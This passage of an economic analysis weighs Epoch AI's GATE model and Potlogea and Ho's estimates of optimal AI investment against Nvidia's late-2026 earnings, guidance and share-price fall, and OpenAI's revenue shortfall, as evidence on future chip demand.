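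Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) reaches almost the opposite result. GATE is a model of the world economy in which a planner decides how much to spend on chips, research and everything else to maximize people's consumption over time. More compute and better software let AI do more kinds of work, the economy grows, and the planner reinvests some of the added output in AI. Investment in compute may exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times the level when Epoch AI published the model. Most of this spending comes before AI earns much, because the planner foresees how valuable AI will become.

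The model suits this question well in some ways. Its technical paper, also called *GATE* (2025), describes a model in which better software raises the output of every installed chip, while better hardware improves only new chips. In the model, chips also wear out or become obsolete quickly, and expanding production faster costs more per chip.

The size of the answer is a problem. Potlogea and Ho (2025) estimate in *AI and explosive growth redux* that the best level of investment in AI for 2025 was $25 trillion, or about 24% of world output. If 10% would have been 50 times actual investment, 24% would have been about 120 times. Allowing for benefits that AI companies can't capture barely changed the estimate. Also assuming that investors are uncertain about how much work AI could ever automate lowered it to about 15% of world output, which is still enormous.

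Potlogea and Ho see this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. They argue that workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, so it could be worth paying a great deal to automate their work sooner. But they can't determine why real investors behave so differently, and they acknowledge that investors may know something the model leaves out. That seems at least as likely as underinvestment. GATE assumes that AI can eventually do any task, given enough compute, and that software can replace a worker without needing a robot. Epoch AI advises against reading the model's results as precise predictions.

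GATE also leaves out both things that could cause a surplus, a sudden improvement in software and an economy that is slow to use it. Potlogea and Ho explain that software efficiency in the model can rise by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grows at absurd rates, such as more than 1,000% a year. The model also omits the time companies take to adopt new technology. GATE does include a reason for people to buy chips long before customers need them, which would shorten or prevent a surplus.

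### Nvidia's sales and its share price

On 17 November 2026, Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended in October, including $107.6 billion from data centres. Total revenue was up 103% from a year earlier, according to NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Q3 Earnings*, and 20% from the previous quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Yet the company's shares fell 42% in under two months. They closed at a record $239.24 in October, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Stock Is Down More Than 40%* (2026), and at $138.81 on 4 December, according to *NVIDIA Aktie* (2026), a German report on the stock.

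The revenue is strong evidence that efficiency gains up to 2026 hadn't reduced chip purchases. It is much weaker evidence about 2027, because customers placed many of these orders well before the quarter began, and while chips are scarce, sales depend on how many Nvidia can get made. One would also expect doubled revenue just before a slowdown of the kind described above, in which orders fall by 73% even though nobody uses fewer chips.

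Nvidia expects revenue of $130 billion next quarter, 12% more than in the October quarter. But NDTV Profit notes that next quarter has an extra week, so the forecast is only about 4% higher per week. Nvidia's forecasts tend to be cautious, though. It beat its $108 billion forecast for the October quarter by 7%, and if it beat the new one by as much, weekly revenue would rise by about 12%. PYMNTS's *Nvidia Signals Business as Usual Under Interim CEO* reports that the company expects strong demand through 2028. Nvidia knows its order book better than outsiders do, but it also has an interest in predicting strong demand.

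Some of the demand depends on Nvidia's support. In August the company disclosed $105 billion of possible liabilities connected with a data centre in Ohio that OpenAI leases, according to Arab News. If a customer can build only because its supplier takes on financial risk for the project, those chip sales are weaker evidence of what AI users will pay for.

Unlike revenue, a share price reflects the profits investors expect in future years. Nvidia's adjusted profit for the quarter was $2.68 a share, or $10.72 a year at that rate. An investor who wanted a return of 8% a year would pay $134 for a share that earned $10.72 every year forever. Nvidia's share price in early December was close to that. The price would also fit a few more years of profit growth followed by a steep fall, which is roughly what happens to a chipmaker when the stock of chips stops growing.

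But that price reflected much more than chip demand. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, resigned on 12 November over his personal conduct, and the board reinstated him on 23 November. His return added nearly $1 trillion to the company's value in a day, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Stock Plunges More Than 7% As AI Sell-Off Deepens*, but it hardly changed how many chips the world needed. The article also lists new tariffs, possible export curbs and the prospect of higher interest rates. Investors may also expect rivals to take some of Nvidia's sales or profit margin, which would lower its share price even if the world bought more chips than ever.

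The drop on 4 December was more clearly connected to demand. It followed a Wall Street Journal report, summarised in NDTV Profit's *Double Whammy?* (2026), that OpenAI's growth had stalled since the end of the third quarter. OpenAI ended November with annualised revenue of $50 billion, about 20% below its internal target for the quarter. Much of the shortfall came from a slow start for its newest model, GPT-6.2, and *NVIDIA Aktie* also mentions competition from Anthropic. Serving customers who moved to Anthropic would still require chips, so one company's bad quarter doesn't show that people want less AI work.

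The largest cloud companies' spending plans for 2027 should be better evidence than Nvidia's revenue or share price. These companies accounted for $60.1 billion, or 56%, of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. According to Flight's figures, their cloud revenue was growing by about 43% a year in the second quarter of 2026, while Nvidia's data-centre sales have since more than doubled in a year. The cloud companies can increase their chip purchases faster than their sales grow only while they or their lenders expect customer demand to catch up.
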